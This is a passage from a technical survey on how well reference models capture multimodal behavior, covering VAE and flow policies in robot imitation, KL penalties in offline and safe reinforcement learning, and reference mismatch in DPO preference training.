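Here $I(A;Z)$ is the information that $z$ carries about the action in that state, and $H(M)$ is the entropy of the mode label, which is $\ln K$ for equally common modes. The other two terms allow for mistakes, where $H_b(\rho)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $\rho$. Recovering two equally common modes perfectly takes 0.69 nats, and recovering them with 10% errors takes 0.37. For four equally common modes, the figures are 1.39 and 0.95.

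Training charges for this information. The loss is the reconstruction error plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over $z$ and the prior. A model that ignores $z$ has no divergence and some reconstruction error $C$, mostly from averaging. The best model can't have a higher total loss than that, and its reconstruction error can't be negative, so

$$I(A;Z) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\beta}.$$

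Doubling $\beta$ therefore halves the most that $z$ can carry. The table shows how often the policy succeeded at different settings.

| $\beta$ | Circle (2 routes) | Sequential (4 routes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 77% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 94% |
| 0.02 | not tested | 73% |
| 0.04 | not tested | 0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0% |
| 0.31 | 17% | not tested |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

According to the inequalities, 90% accuracy is impossible once $\beta$ exceeds 1.25 on Circle or 0.365 on Sequential. In practice, the modes disappeared at much lower values, so keeping $\beta$ below these limits does not guarantee that the modes are preserved.

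ACT, a robot-imitation method built on a variational autoencoder, sets $\beta$ to 10 by default. Datres and colleagues say this probably produces policies with a single mode, and a rough calculation supports this. If all actions lie between −1 and 1, a decoder that always outputs zero has an average absolute error of at most 1. So $C$ is at most 1, and the latent variable $z$ can carry at most 0.1 nats, far less than two equally common modes need. Datres and colleagues tested $\beta$ only up to about 5.

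Very weak regularization also has a drawback, as the first row for Circle shows. When the policy acts, it draws $z$ from the prior and may get values that the decoder never saw in training. The $1/\beta$ limit does not apply to variants that match only the overall distribution of $z$ to the prior, rather than the distribution for each action. In one such variant, 72% of paths were valid when $z$ came from the encoder, but only 57% when it came from the prior.

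### Why a continuous map crosses the gap

In the steering example, if a flow policy's noise changes gradually from a value that produces a left turn to one that produces a right turn, the action also changes gradually, so it passes through every value in between, including 0. With more action dimensions, the action might go around a particular bad value, but it still has to leave one mode before it enters the other.

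The probability that falls in the gap depends on the map's *Lipschitz constant* $L$, the most the action can change per unit of noise. A band of noise values at least $1.4/L$ wide maps into the gap between −0.7 and 0.7. If left and right are equally common, this band sits in the middle of the bell curve, where noise is most likely.

| Lipschitz constant $L$ | Smallest possible share of samples in the gap |
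|---|---|
| 2 | 27% |
| 10 | 5.6% |
| 56 | 1% |
| 560 | 0.1% |

This argument comes from Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* They prove that exactly producing two equally common Gaussians of width $\sigma$, with centers $d$ apart, requires $L \ge \sigma e^{d^2/8\sigma^2}$. In the steering example, that is about $5 \times 10^{20}$, which no network will reach. But an exact match isn't necessary, since $L = 56$ is enough to reduce the bridge mass to 1%.

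A smooth map can also put less probability in the gap by nearly dropping a mode. With $L = 2$, a map that sends only 1% of the noise to the right turn can move the band of noise that maps to the gap into the tail of the bell curve, which reduces the band's probability from 27% to about 4%. So there can be a trade-off between putting probability in the gap and underweighting a mode.

Datres and colleagues extend the argument to many modes. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between two modes, and $N$ the number of modes to which the policy gives a probability above $\tau$. Then

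$$N \;\le\; 1 + \left\lfloor \frac{2\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,|\Phi^{-1}(\tau)| + 1\right)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\tau} \cdot \frac{L}{\Delta} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. The noise regions that lead to different modes must be at least $\Delta/L$ apart. Each region therefore needs a margin around it that no other region can share, and the total probability of the noise is one, so only a limited number of regions fit.

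On its own, this bound is weak. For $\tau = 1\%$, it becomes $N \le 1 + \lfloor 545\,L/\Delta \rfloor$, so 16 modes require a ratio $L/\Delta$ of only 0.03. A second inequality, which includes the bridge mass $B$, is more informative:

$$L\,B \;\ge\; (N-1)\,\frac{\Delta}{2}\,\varphi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. To give each of 16 modes more than 1% and keep the bridge mass at 1% or less, $L/\Delta$ must be at least 20.

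### How sharp trained samplers are

Diffusion and flow models have an advantage here because they apply their network many times, and the stretching multiplies. Ten steps that each stretch distances by a factor of 1.5 give a total factor of about 58. Salmona and colleagues think this probably explains why diffusion did best in their tests. They trained three kinds of model on two narrow, widely separated Gaussians. A variational autoencoder put many samples in the gap between them. A generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce samples that a second network misclassifies as real, avoided the gap but lost parts of the distribution. The diffusion model had neither problem. It also kept the modes apart on noisy images of two digits, but got their proportions wrong.

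A diffusion model with many steps can still put some probability in the gap between modes. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a 1,000-step diffusion model on 50,000 points from three narrow Gaussians centered at 1, 2 and 3. Among 100 million samples, some fell between neighboring modes, where there was no training data. The true score changes sharply between modes, but the network learned a smoother version. Samples in the gaps became rarer with more training data and with more steps.

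They also became rarer when the modes were further apart. This is consistent with the bounds above, which compare maps with a fixed Lipschitz constant, because training can find a steeper map when the modes are further apart.

On the navigation tasks, Datres and colleagues estimated the sharpness of a ten-step flow policy from its steepest observed change between two routes. This gives a lower bound on $L$.

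| Task | Routes | Estimated $L/\Delta$ | Interpolated noise points with invalid paths | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| Radial | 16 | 2.63 | about half | 0.47 |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.67 | more than half | 0.41 |

For the fourth column, they drew 4,096 noise samples and chose 100 pairs that led to valid paths along different routes. They then checked 101 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the samples in each pair. The column shows the share of those points that gave an invalid path, such as one that hits an obstacle.

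This is not the share of invalid paths among the policy's own samples, because every line joins two different routes and so has to cross a boundary, while an ordinary sample may be far from any boundary. Points near the middle of a line are also unusual. In the 120-dimensional noise, the midpoint between two typical samples is closer to the origin than all but about one sample in a million.

The failure rate is a more direct measure, because the policy follows each sampled path unchanged. Of the sampled paths, 53% were invalid on Radial and 59% on Corridor. These rates are close to the interpolated fractions, although the two measures can differ.

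Smoother samplers did worse, as the theory predicts, but four tasks are too few to isolate the cause. The two hard tasks also have many more routes, and 16 corridors in a small square leave little room for ordinary errors. With 16 routes above 1% each, the second inequality accounts for a bridge mass of at most about 8% on Radial, so it can't explain most of the failures there. The variational autoencoder succeeded about equally often on the two hard tasks (0.48 and 0.47). The flow policy's success rates on the easy tasks averaged 0.94 and 0.91 over three training runs, lower than in the table.

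### Diffusion policies that drop a mode

On the navigation tasks, the flow and diffusion policies used nearly every route. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, found much less variety in robot manipulation. In their version of Push-T, the block starts 180° from its target, so the robot can turn it either way. They included the mirror image of every demonstration in the same training batch, so the two directions appeared equally often. The diffusion policies they trained still used their preferred direction in 97.6% of runs on average, and eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 runs. The preferred direction varied from one policy to another, so the task itself did not favor either one.

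Sparse data is a less likely explanation here, though Pan and colleagues suggested it as a reason why their flow policy also kept to one side on Push-T. Zhang and colleagues built an exact denoiser from the demonstrations for this starting view and ran it with the same number of steps, and it produced both directions about equally. From 256 noise samples, it reached 174 different demonstrated action sequences, while the trained policies reached 2.6 on average. The cause must therefore be the trained network rather than the limited number of steps.

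They then measured how much the predicted action changes as the noisy input moves from one mode toward the other, at the noise level where the modes begin to separate. The change was 4.29 for the exact denoiser but only 0.24 for the trained network. Even the exact denoiser predicts an average at high noise and splits it later. They argue that randomly pairing actions with noise in training makes this split hard to learn, so a trained network may split the average too weakly. A small imbalance in training can then push nearly every sample to one side.

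### Giving each mode its own noise

Zhang and colleagues propose changing only how actions are paired with noise samples. In each training batch, they choose the pairing with the smallest total distance. Suppose a batch has two left turns (−1) and two right turns (+1), and the noise samples are −1.2, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.9. The left turns get the two negative samples and the right turns get the two positive ones. The network can then learn which noise leads to which turn, without anyone labeling the modes.

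The table gives the share of runs that used the least common mode, followed by the success rate or, for Push-T, how much of the target the block covers.

| Task | Least common mode: random pairing | Least common mode: matched pairing | Success: random pairing | Success: matched pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2.4% | 35% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stack Blocks | 3.3% | 20% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Place Bread | 4.4% | 33% | 100% | 97.8% |
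| Place Shoe (4 modes) | 0% | 16% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Rotate QR Code (4 modes) | 0% | 11% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Fruit-to-Plate (real robot) | 0% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Can-to-Bin (real robot) | 0% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

Matching brought back every missing mode, though not always in the right proportion, and success fell on five of the seven tasks. The recovered mode in Rotate QR Code succeeded in only 40% of its runs. A policy that does a task reliably in one way can therefore score higher than one that has learned all the ways less well. The real-robot results come from one training run per method.

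Matching may also make the model a worse reference. A diffusion network's prediction gives the score only if the noise is independent of the action, and matching removes that independence. Penalties that use the score or compare denoising steps would then rely on a distorted estimate of the demonstrators' distribution, even if the samples look better.

When the modes are labeled, a more direct approach is to give each mode its own cluster of starting noise. Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, prove that an exact flow already divides the noise into separate zones, each with the same probability as its mode. In a trained flow policy with four routes, however, the zones overlapped. When the starting noise was centered on the average for one of the two outer routes, the policy produced that route in only 62% of runs for one route and 56% for the other.

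The method moves the clusters apart where the demonstrations diverge and merges them where the demonstrations agree. When 10% of the demonstrations used one mode, the policy still followed that mode on request more than 90% of the time. On real robots, it used the requested mode in 84% of runs, compared with 41% for a flow policy that received the label as an ordinary input.

Drawing the noise from separate clusters should also reduce the bridge, because little noise then falls where the map crosses the gap. In the steering example with $L = 2$, replacing the single bell curve with two of the same width, centered at −3 and +3, lowers the smallest possible share of probability in the gap from 27% to about 0.4%.

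### What each error does to a KL penalty

For each reference in the steering example, the table gives the penalty, in nats, for a policy that always turns right and for one that steers at the obstacle. Both policies have a standard deviation of 0.1. The third reference spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the gap.

| Reference | Always right | At the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| True mixture | 0.69 | 42.7 |
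| Averaged Gaussian | 2.31 | 1.81 |
| Both turns, with a 1% bridge | 0.70 | 5.8 |
| Right turn reduced to 2.4% | 3.7 | 43.7 |
| Right turn missing | 200 | 50 |

If the model misses a mode, the learner can't take the good actions in it, such as the right turn, however much better they are. This is usually the safer error, because a learner restricted to the left turn may be slow but still passes the obstacle. Cohen and colleagues designed their cautious imitator to err in this direction by underestimating probabilities.

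The reference with a 1% bridge is far better than the averaged Gaussian, but it loses most of the true mixture's protection against bad actions. The learner will steer into the obstacle if the value function overestimates the value of hitting it by about $5\alpha$, compared with $42\alpha$ under the true mixture. Making the bridge ten times smaller raises this threshold by only $2.3\alpha$.

The penalty is also the same for a bridge as for a real mode of equal probability. A learner that keeps to one part of the reference has a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is that part's probability, which is 4.6 nats if the part has a probability of 1%. If the flow policy for Radial were the reference, a learner that followed only its invalid paths would have a penalty of 0.6 nats, compared with about 3.5 for one that kept to a single valid route.

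The sampling process may contain information that the penalty lacks. Aithal and colleagues found that when a sample is going to land in a gap, the diffusion model's prediction of the final result keeps changing during the last steps. On synthetic data, a filter based on this removed over 95% of the samples outside the data's support and kept 96% of those inside it. Such a filter could help methods that rank sampled actions or measure the distance to them. It wouldn't change a KL penalty, because that depends on the model's density and not on which samples the filter keeps.

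## Whether a better reference gives a better or safer policy

A reference that keeps both turns and puts little probability on the gap between them gives sensible penalties. Whether the learner then acts better also depends on its value function, its optimizer and the data. Competing methods differ in all of these at once, so benchmark rankings can't isolate the effect of the reference. Experiments that change one part and keep the rest fixed are more useful. In one such experiment, replacing SPOT's variational autoencoder with a cloned Gaussian lowered its total scores.

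### Four divergences, similar scores

In 2019, Wu and colleagues rebuilt the early offline methods inside one algorithm so they could vary one part at a time. For the distance measure, they tried MMD and KL with a cloned policy, and KL and Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other) without one.

None of the four distances was consistently better across four simulated robots with five datasets each. KL performed similarly with and without a clone of the behavior policy, and this comparison is close to a test of whether that stand-in matters. Distances designed to compare supports also brought no clear benefit.

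Kumar and colleagues found MMD better than KL. Wu and colleagues reproduced that ranking when they applied settings tuned for MMD to KL, but not when they tuned each separately. They tried 30 combinations of learning rate and penalty strength for each variant and robot, and picked the best by running the policies in the real environment, which a truly offline learner can't do.

These data could hardly have revealed problems with an averaged reference, though, because each dataset came from one partly trained policy, usually mixed with a noisier copy of it and some random actions. That produces a single peak with a broad background, which a Gaussian centered on the peak fits reasonably well. The researchers suspected that the noise led to more variety in the states than in the actions taken in any one state. They expected the choice of distance to matter more in problems with fewer states.

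### Replacing only the Gaussian policy

*A Behavior Regularized Implicit Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests the effect of the learned policy's shape. Its *implicit policy* is a network that turns a state and random noise into an action, so the policy can have several modes, but its density has no formula. The method needs no cloned reference, because a second network learns to distinguish the policy's actions from recorded ones, and the policy is penalized when the two can be told apart. One experiment replaces the implicit policy with a Gaussian and keeps everything else the same. The table groups the paper's 16 D4RL datasets by task.

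| Tasks | Datasets | Implicit policy | Gaussian policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 3 | 50.9 | 9.7 |
| Locomotion | 9 | 52.1 | 50.8 |
| Hand turning a pen | 3 | 71.9 | 69.4 |
| Hand opening a door | 1 | 103.0 | 38.9 |
| All | 16 | 58.8 | 45.9 |

The maze and door tasks account for about 90% of the total gain. Yang and colleagues attribute the near tie in locomotion to data collected by single-mode policies. The maze data came from a controller whose actions depended on more than the current state, so they can show movement in several directions from the same position.

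In the smallest maze, the Gaussian policy never produced actions from two of the clusters in the data. It dropped these modes rather than averaging them, and may have lost short routes to the goal as a result. The experiment supports using flexible policies when the data have several modes, but it doesn't test whether a better reference helps, because it had no reference policy.

### Merged data and larger networks

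Cetin and colleagues' result seems to point the other way. Their test collection, MOOD, covers 15 tasks for four simulated bodies: a cheetah, a walker, a quadruped and a humanoid. They trained a separate agent on each task, kept a random 10% of its training history, merged the histories for each body, and recalculated the rewards for whichever task the offline learner had to solve. For every body except the humanoid, they also added recordings of an agent that had only explored.

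The humanoid results changed most. A score of 100 equals the best recorded run.

| Method | One task's data, small network | Merged data, small network | Merged data, large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 74.8 | 26.1 | 92.1 |
| AWAC | 70.6 | 18.2 | 88.3 |
| TD3+BC | 47.1 | 11.7 | 86.2 |

The small networks had two layers of 256 units. The large policy network had five layers of 1,024, while the large value networks had only three layers of 256. The runs in the last column also used five value networks instead of two, which made little difference on its own.

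Plain TD3, which has no term to keep it near the data, improved from a total of 184 to 240 across the four bodies when the data were merged. This suggests that the constraint was partly why the extra data were harmful. But TD3 scored only about 4 on the humanoid with either dataset, so removing the constraint did not solve the problem there.

In over 50,000 experiments, Cetin and colleagues tested several other explanations. They added value networks to reduce overestimation, changed how AWAC samples good actions, and sampled 50 actions from the finished policy to take the one with the highest estimated value. None of these changes helped nearly as much as network size. Choosing among 50 actions raised AWAC's score on the quadruped from 87 to 96 but lowered it on the humanoid from 88 to 79, perhaps because the humanoid data had no exploratory recordings to keep the value estimates accurate.

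The larger policies still had only one mode per state. Since performance recovered anyway, averaging within a single state probably hadn't limited it. Averaging across similar states is harder to rule out. A larger network can change its output more sharply between states, so it can follow one recorded behavior in one state and a different one in a nearby state. The larger policies may therefore have averaged less even though they were the same type of policy, but this effect can't be distinguished by score from a better fit in general.

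The large versions of AWAC and IQL also beat Diffusion-QL's published scores on D4RL. On nine locomotion datasets, AWAC totaled 816 and IQL 811, compared with 791 for Diffusion-QL. On AntMaze, AWAC totaled 425 and IQL 463, compared with 418. The comparison is uneven because Diffusion-QL kept its original network size, but it shows that a larger network can improve scores as much as the ability to represent several modes.

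### When a blurrier reference did better

The same researchers had found that AWAC's Gaussian ended up far from its target. To try to fix this, they fitted a detailed model of the behavior policy, with a mixture of ten components for each action dimension, and used it as the reference for TD3. The learner did about as well as TD3+BC with forward KL, but its performance collapsed with reverse KL, which should have let it settle on one good mode.

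They then deliberately made the reference worse by fixing the width of its components at 0.2 or 0.5. Its fit to the data fell from 1.09 bits per dimension to 0.01 and −0.54, yet the learner did better. They changed almost nothing else in this experiment.

The steering example suggests why. An accurate reference can keep a single-action policy at the left turn even when the right turn is better. The table shows how steeply the value function must rise for the policy to leave the left turn, and how much the function would have to overrate steering into the obstacle before the learner preferred that to turning.

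| Width of each mode | Slope needed to cross the gap | Overestimate needed to prefer the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $97\alpha$ | $49\alpha$ |
| 0.2 | $22\alpha$ | $12\alpha$ |
| 0.5 | $2.1\alpha$ | $1.3\alpha$ |

Blurring makes it easier to leave a poor mode, but it removes most of the protection against the gap. A blurred reference could therefore raise average return while making the policy less safe. In a compatible explanation, Cetin and colleagues attribute the collapse to the learner quickly matching some part of the recorded behavior, possibly a poor part, and then no longer improving its value.

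Making AWAC's policy more flexible, by adding flow layers or using a mixture of five Gaussians, slowed learning and led to a similar collapse. Yet the same policies did better than the ordinary Gaussian policy when the learner could interact with the environment. The collapse also occurred on data from a single task, so it wasn't specific to mixed behavior.

Other results suggest that the training procedure caused the MOOD failures. In Li and Levine's tests, an advantage-weighted flow policy did far worse than QAM, even though the two have the same optimum. Yang and colleagues used a different objective to train a flexible policy offline, and it did not collapse. The MOOD failures are therefore weak evidence against flexible policies in general. They more strongly suggest that a more accurate density does not necessarily help a learner that climbs the density's gradient.

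### Actions off the data and the worst outcomes

A policy can have a high average return and still fail disastrously in rare episodes. Gong (2026) notes in *RS-Diffuser* that diffusion planners typically don't account for risk and may therefore miss rare catastrophes. One measure that reflects them is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which at level 0.1 is the average return over the worst tenth of episodes.

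Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2025) prove in *RAMAC* that a small change in a policy can greatly change its CVaR, here the average score over the worst tenth of its actions. If scores lie in a range of width $R$, changing the policy by a total variation of $\delta$ can change the CVaR by up to $R\delta/0.1$. A policy that moves 1% of its actions into the gap could therefore lower its CVaR by a tenth of the range.

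RADAC trains a diffusion policy to both fit the recorded actions and raise CVaR. To estimate CVaR, its value network predicts the distribution of returns instead of only the average. The tests used simulated robots with random penalties for risky behavior. For example, a cheetah that runs too fast has a 5% chance at each step of losing 70 points.

One of the competing methods, ORAAC, samples an action from a variational autoencoder fitted to the demonstrations, then adds a learned correction of limited size. *Diffusion policies for risk-averse behavior modeling in offline reinforcement learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version that uses a diffusion model instead. Comparing the two comes close to testing the effect of a better reference. The table shows results on data from a mediocre and an expert policy. An action counts as off the data if it is unusually far from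 the nearest action recorded in similar states.

| Robot | Measure | ORAAC, autoencoder | ORAAC, diffusion | RADAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Actions off the data | 29.3% | 35.4% | 1.2% |
| Cheetah | Worst-tenth return | 743 | 455 | 805 |
| Walker | Actions off the data | 5.6% | 18.5% | 1.0% |
| Walker | Worst-tenth return | 359 | 318 | 573 |
| Hopper | Actions off the data | 11.6% | 22.7% | 1.2% |
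| Hopper | Worst-tenth return | 375 | 240 | 801 |

The diffusion version did worse on both measures for all three robots. On recordings of a policy's training history, it had a better worst-tenth return for two of the three robots. The cheetah's rate of off-data actions varied widely between runs, so only the walker and hopper differences are reasonably clear.

A good reference can't help much if the learner changes the action after sampling it. In the steering example, suppose the reference is the true mixture and the learner may shift each sampled action by up to 0.5. If the value function overrates the gap, the learner can move nearly every turn into it. Fukazawa and colleagues saw this in a toy problem where the recorded actions formed a ring around a central cluster. Every version of ORAAC they tried, whichever generative model it used, put many actions in the empty space between the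 ring and the cluster. RADAC avoids this because its data-fitting loss applies to the policy that acts, including the value function's changes.

The toy problem also shows that a reference can fit the demonstrators well and still favor unsafe behavior. The ring holds 80% of the recorded actions. Actions there earn 9 on average before a 5% chance of a 40-point penalty, which lowers their expected reward to 7. The central cluster reliably earns about 5. Reverse KL to the true distribution is 0.22 nats for a policy that keeps to the ring and 1.61 for one that keeps to the center. Even a perfect reference favors the risky ring, because most demonstrators chose it.

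An experiment with the walker separates the two parts of RADAC's objective.

| Training objective | Average return | Worst-tenth return | Actions off the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the data and raise CVaR | 586 | 128 | 0.5% |
| Fit the data only | 617 | −96 | 0.5% |
| Raise CVaR only | −14 | −53 | 63% |

Training the policy only to fit the data kept its behavior close to the demonstrations but did not prevent bad episodes. When trained only to raise CVaR, the policy mostly strayed from the demonstrated behavior and failed. The full method needed both parts, although this comparison used only three training runs per version.

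RADAC's lead over other methods is less certain than it appears in the main results. In those results, it had the highest average return over the worst tenth of episodes on all six datasets, but it led on only two when the researchers evaluated every method at the same fixed point in training. The main results also use 50 episodes per dataset, so each of these averages covers only five episodes.

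### When the demonstrators break the limit

In some applications, each step has both a reward and a cost that measures harm, and the learner must keep its expected total cost below a set limit. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines such a limit with a multimodal reference. Its method, DRCORL, trains a fast Gaussian policy and penalizes the policy's reverse KL from a diffusion model of the demonstrations, using the diffusion model's score as SRPO does.

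Several networks estimate future cost, and the learner uses their average plus a multiple of their spread, so disagreement between them raises the estimate. When the estimate is well below the limit, the learner updates the policy to maximize reward. When it is well above, the learner updates the policy to minimize cost. Near the limit, the learner blends the two gradients, and if they conflict, it first removes the part of each that opposes the other.

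The table compares DRCORL with plain behavior cloning on four robots that have speed limits. A reward of 1 matches that of the best recorded episode, and a cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Robot | Cloning: reward | Cloning: cost | DRCORL: reward | DRCORL: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99 | 4.36 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Cheetah | 0.98 | 19.04 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.76 | 12.14 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
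| Walker | 0.78 | 5.38 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

DRCORL was the only one of seven methods to stay within the cost limit on all four robots, and it lost little reward in doing so. Cloning exceeded the limit by a factor of 4 to 19, so staying close to the demonstrators can't explain DRCORL's safety. DRCORL had to depart from much of the recorded behavior, and it used the cost estimates to decide how. The reference may have kept those estimates meaningful by holding the policy near recorded actions, but the main experiments don't test this because they varied the cost limit and the strength of the penalty, not the reference.

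Guo and colleagues also prove that if the KL divergence between the learned and behavior policies is at most $\epsilon$ in both directions, the learned policy's cost is at most the demonstrators' cost plus a term that grows with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This bound gives little assurance of safety when the demonstrators themselves exceed the cost limit. The added term is also large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, costs of up to 1 per step and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it is around 1,400, although no policy's discounted cost can exceed 100. The KL condition also excludes a policy that always turns right, because its forward KL from the drivers is enormous.

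### Measurements that would separate the views

Counting off-data actions doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the count includes both actions in the gap between the modes and actions beyond them. The count also depends on the detector. One of the checks in *RAMAC* fits a single Gaussian to all the recorded states and actions. In the steering example, such a detector would rate driving at the obstacle as the most typical action.

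A sharper test would count actions in the gap at equal KL. Suppose two learners can each move up to 2 nats from their reference, which is the averaged policy for one and the true mixture for the other. With the averaged reference, a narrow policy can steer at the obstacle (1.81 nats) but can't always turn right (2.31 nats). With the true mixture, always turning right is within the limit (0.69 nats), while steering at the obstacle is far outside it (42.7 nats). If the averaged reference does harm, the two learners should differ greatly in how often they choose actions in the gap, even if their average returns are similar.

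Researchers could run this test on demonstrations generated by a program, so that they know the true behavior policy. Both learners should use the same network and value function, with an overestimate deliberately added in the gap between the demonstrated behaviors. Raising the overestimate step by step would show how much error each reference can withstand.

The rival views lead to different predictions. If modeling every mode matters most, improving the reference should make gap actions rarer with everything else unchanged. If the choice of constraint matters more, replacing KL with distance to sampled actions should make them rarer even with the same model of the demonstrators. If states with more than one mode are rare in practice, every learner should have a gap rate near zero on ordinary recordings, except in those states. And if staying close to any imitator is too weak a safeguard,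 a perfect reference should keep the learner out of the gap in familiar states but not prevent harmful actions in new ones.

Such tests need far more episodes than most of these experiments used. If a policy completes 50 episodes without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as about 6%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 episodes without a crash.

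## Reference models that write one token at a time

An ordinary language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, rather than a point on a scale as a steering policy does. This *categorical distribution* has no mean that could fall between two modes.

Suppose half the people who answered a question began formally, with "Certainly", and half casually, with "Sure". Cloning minimizes $-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of writers who used token $i$ and $q_i$ is the model's probability for it. The minimum is at $q_i = p_i$, so the model learns to give each of these openings 50% and any other opening 0%. The model still averages the writers' probabilities, but this is harmless because no token lies halfway between "Certainly" and "Sure".

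The rest of the answer doesn't have to blend the two styles either, because the model sees what it has already written:

$$\pi(y|x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \,|\, x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far. After "Certainly", the model predicts how the formal writers continued.

In fine-tuning, the KL penalty is usually a sum over tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common estimate for each token as $\beta\left(\log \pi(y_t|x,y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\right)$, where $\beta$ is the penalty's weight (called $\alpha$ until now). For a policy that always answers formally, the penalty is $\beta \ln 2$ at the first token and zero after that, however long the answer is. The divergence is therefore $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, the same as for always turning right at the obstacle when the reference is correct.

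In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fit models to targets with several peaks. Unlike a Gaussian, a categorical model recovered the target's peaks under both forward and reverse KL. So literal averaging comes from using a restricted family of models, and a model that predicts one token at a time has no such restriction on its next token.

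### Mixed writers and poor text

Seeing the earlier tokens helps only if the model uses them. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) built a toy language of three-token sequences, drawn from three possible tokens, where a sequence is valid if its last token matches its first. He took a model that sees only the previous token and fitted it to a distribution of valid sequences. The best fit in forward KL produced a valid sequence 39% of the time, only slightly more often than the 33% from choosing tokens at random. This is the same obstacle as before, since each token is plausible after the previous one but most of the sequences match nothing in the data.

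A modern language model conditions on all the text so far, so it doesn't have to mix different writers' conventions. If half the writers use meters and half use feet, a good model will infer from the first measurement which kind of writer it is imitating and continue in the same units. An imperfect model might switch halfway. It is only a conjecture that large models mix conflicting conventions often enough to distort a KL penalty.

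There is a firmer argument that maximum likelihood leaves some probability on poor text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL, so it has the same weakness as cloning in the driving example. Small mistakes at each token add up over a long answer, just as the clone's rare turns toward the obstacle add up.

If the reference wrongly gives a bad continuation a probability of 0.1%, a learner that always picks it incurs a penalty of 6.9 nats. With $\beta = 0.001$, that is 0.007 units of reward, which a small error in the reward model could outweigh. The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the true figure will depend on the model and the text. The training data also contain plenty of bad writing, which even a perfect clone would reproduce. In unfamiliar situations, a learner can also exploit the imitator's uncertainty,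 as in Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the silent teacher.

### When the reference prefers the rejected answer

The best-measured problem is that a reference model can produce both a good answer and a bad one but rank the bad one higher. This matters most in *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a popular method for training on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other.

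The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model to these pairs and then maximizes the reward with a KL penalty. DPO skips the reward model by using the formula for the penalized optimum, $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

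The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two rewards are compared. DPO then assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma\left(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\right)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Writing $\Delta = \ln \pi(y^+) - \ln \pi(y^-)$ for a model's *margin* in favor of the preferred answer, the loss for one pair is

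$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\right),$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ belongs to the model in training. The loss rewards the model for favoring the preferred answer *more than the reference does*. Whether the model favors it at all doesn't enter.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call the result *premature satisfaction*. The training signal is weighted by $\sigma\left(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\right)$. In their example, $\beta = 1$, the reference has a margin of −3 and the model has improved to −1. The model still assigns the rejected answer a higher probability, but the weight has fallen to 0.12, compared with 0.73 without the reference. Practitioners usually set $\beta$ much lower, but margins add up over a whole answer, and at $\beta = 0.1$, margins of −30 and −10 give the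 same weights.

About 45% of the training pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, were misranked, meaning they had a negative margin, even under a reference that had already gone through preference training. Some of these negative margins may reflect length rather than quality, because the margin sums log-probabilities over all tokens and a longer answer usually has a lower total.

The remedy, HyPO, replaces $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with $\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}})$, so the method ignores the reference on pairs that the reference ranks incorrectly and changes nothing for the others. In the example above, the weight returns to 0.73. In one controlled run, the model ranked 60.4% of test pairs correctly with HyPO, compared with 55.9% with DPO. Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, HyPO's win rates on two chat benchmarks were on average 41.2% higher than DPO's in relative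 terms.

That headline figure also includes the effects of a stronger reference and an extra margin that the model has to exceed. When Yuan and colleagues removed these additions for the two Llama models, clipping alone accounted for about 4.7 of the 8.9 percentage points by which the full method's average win rate exceeded DPO's. Clipping can also hurt when a label is wrong and the reference correctly favored the other answer, because HyPO then pushes the model harder toward the worse answer.

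Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, go further and argue that a bad enough reference breaks the link between the two methods. The margin of the RLHF optimum is

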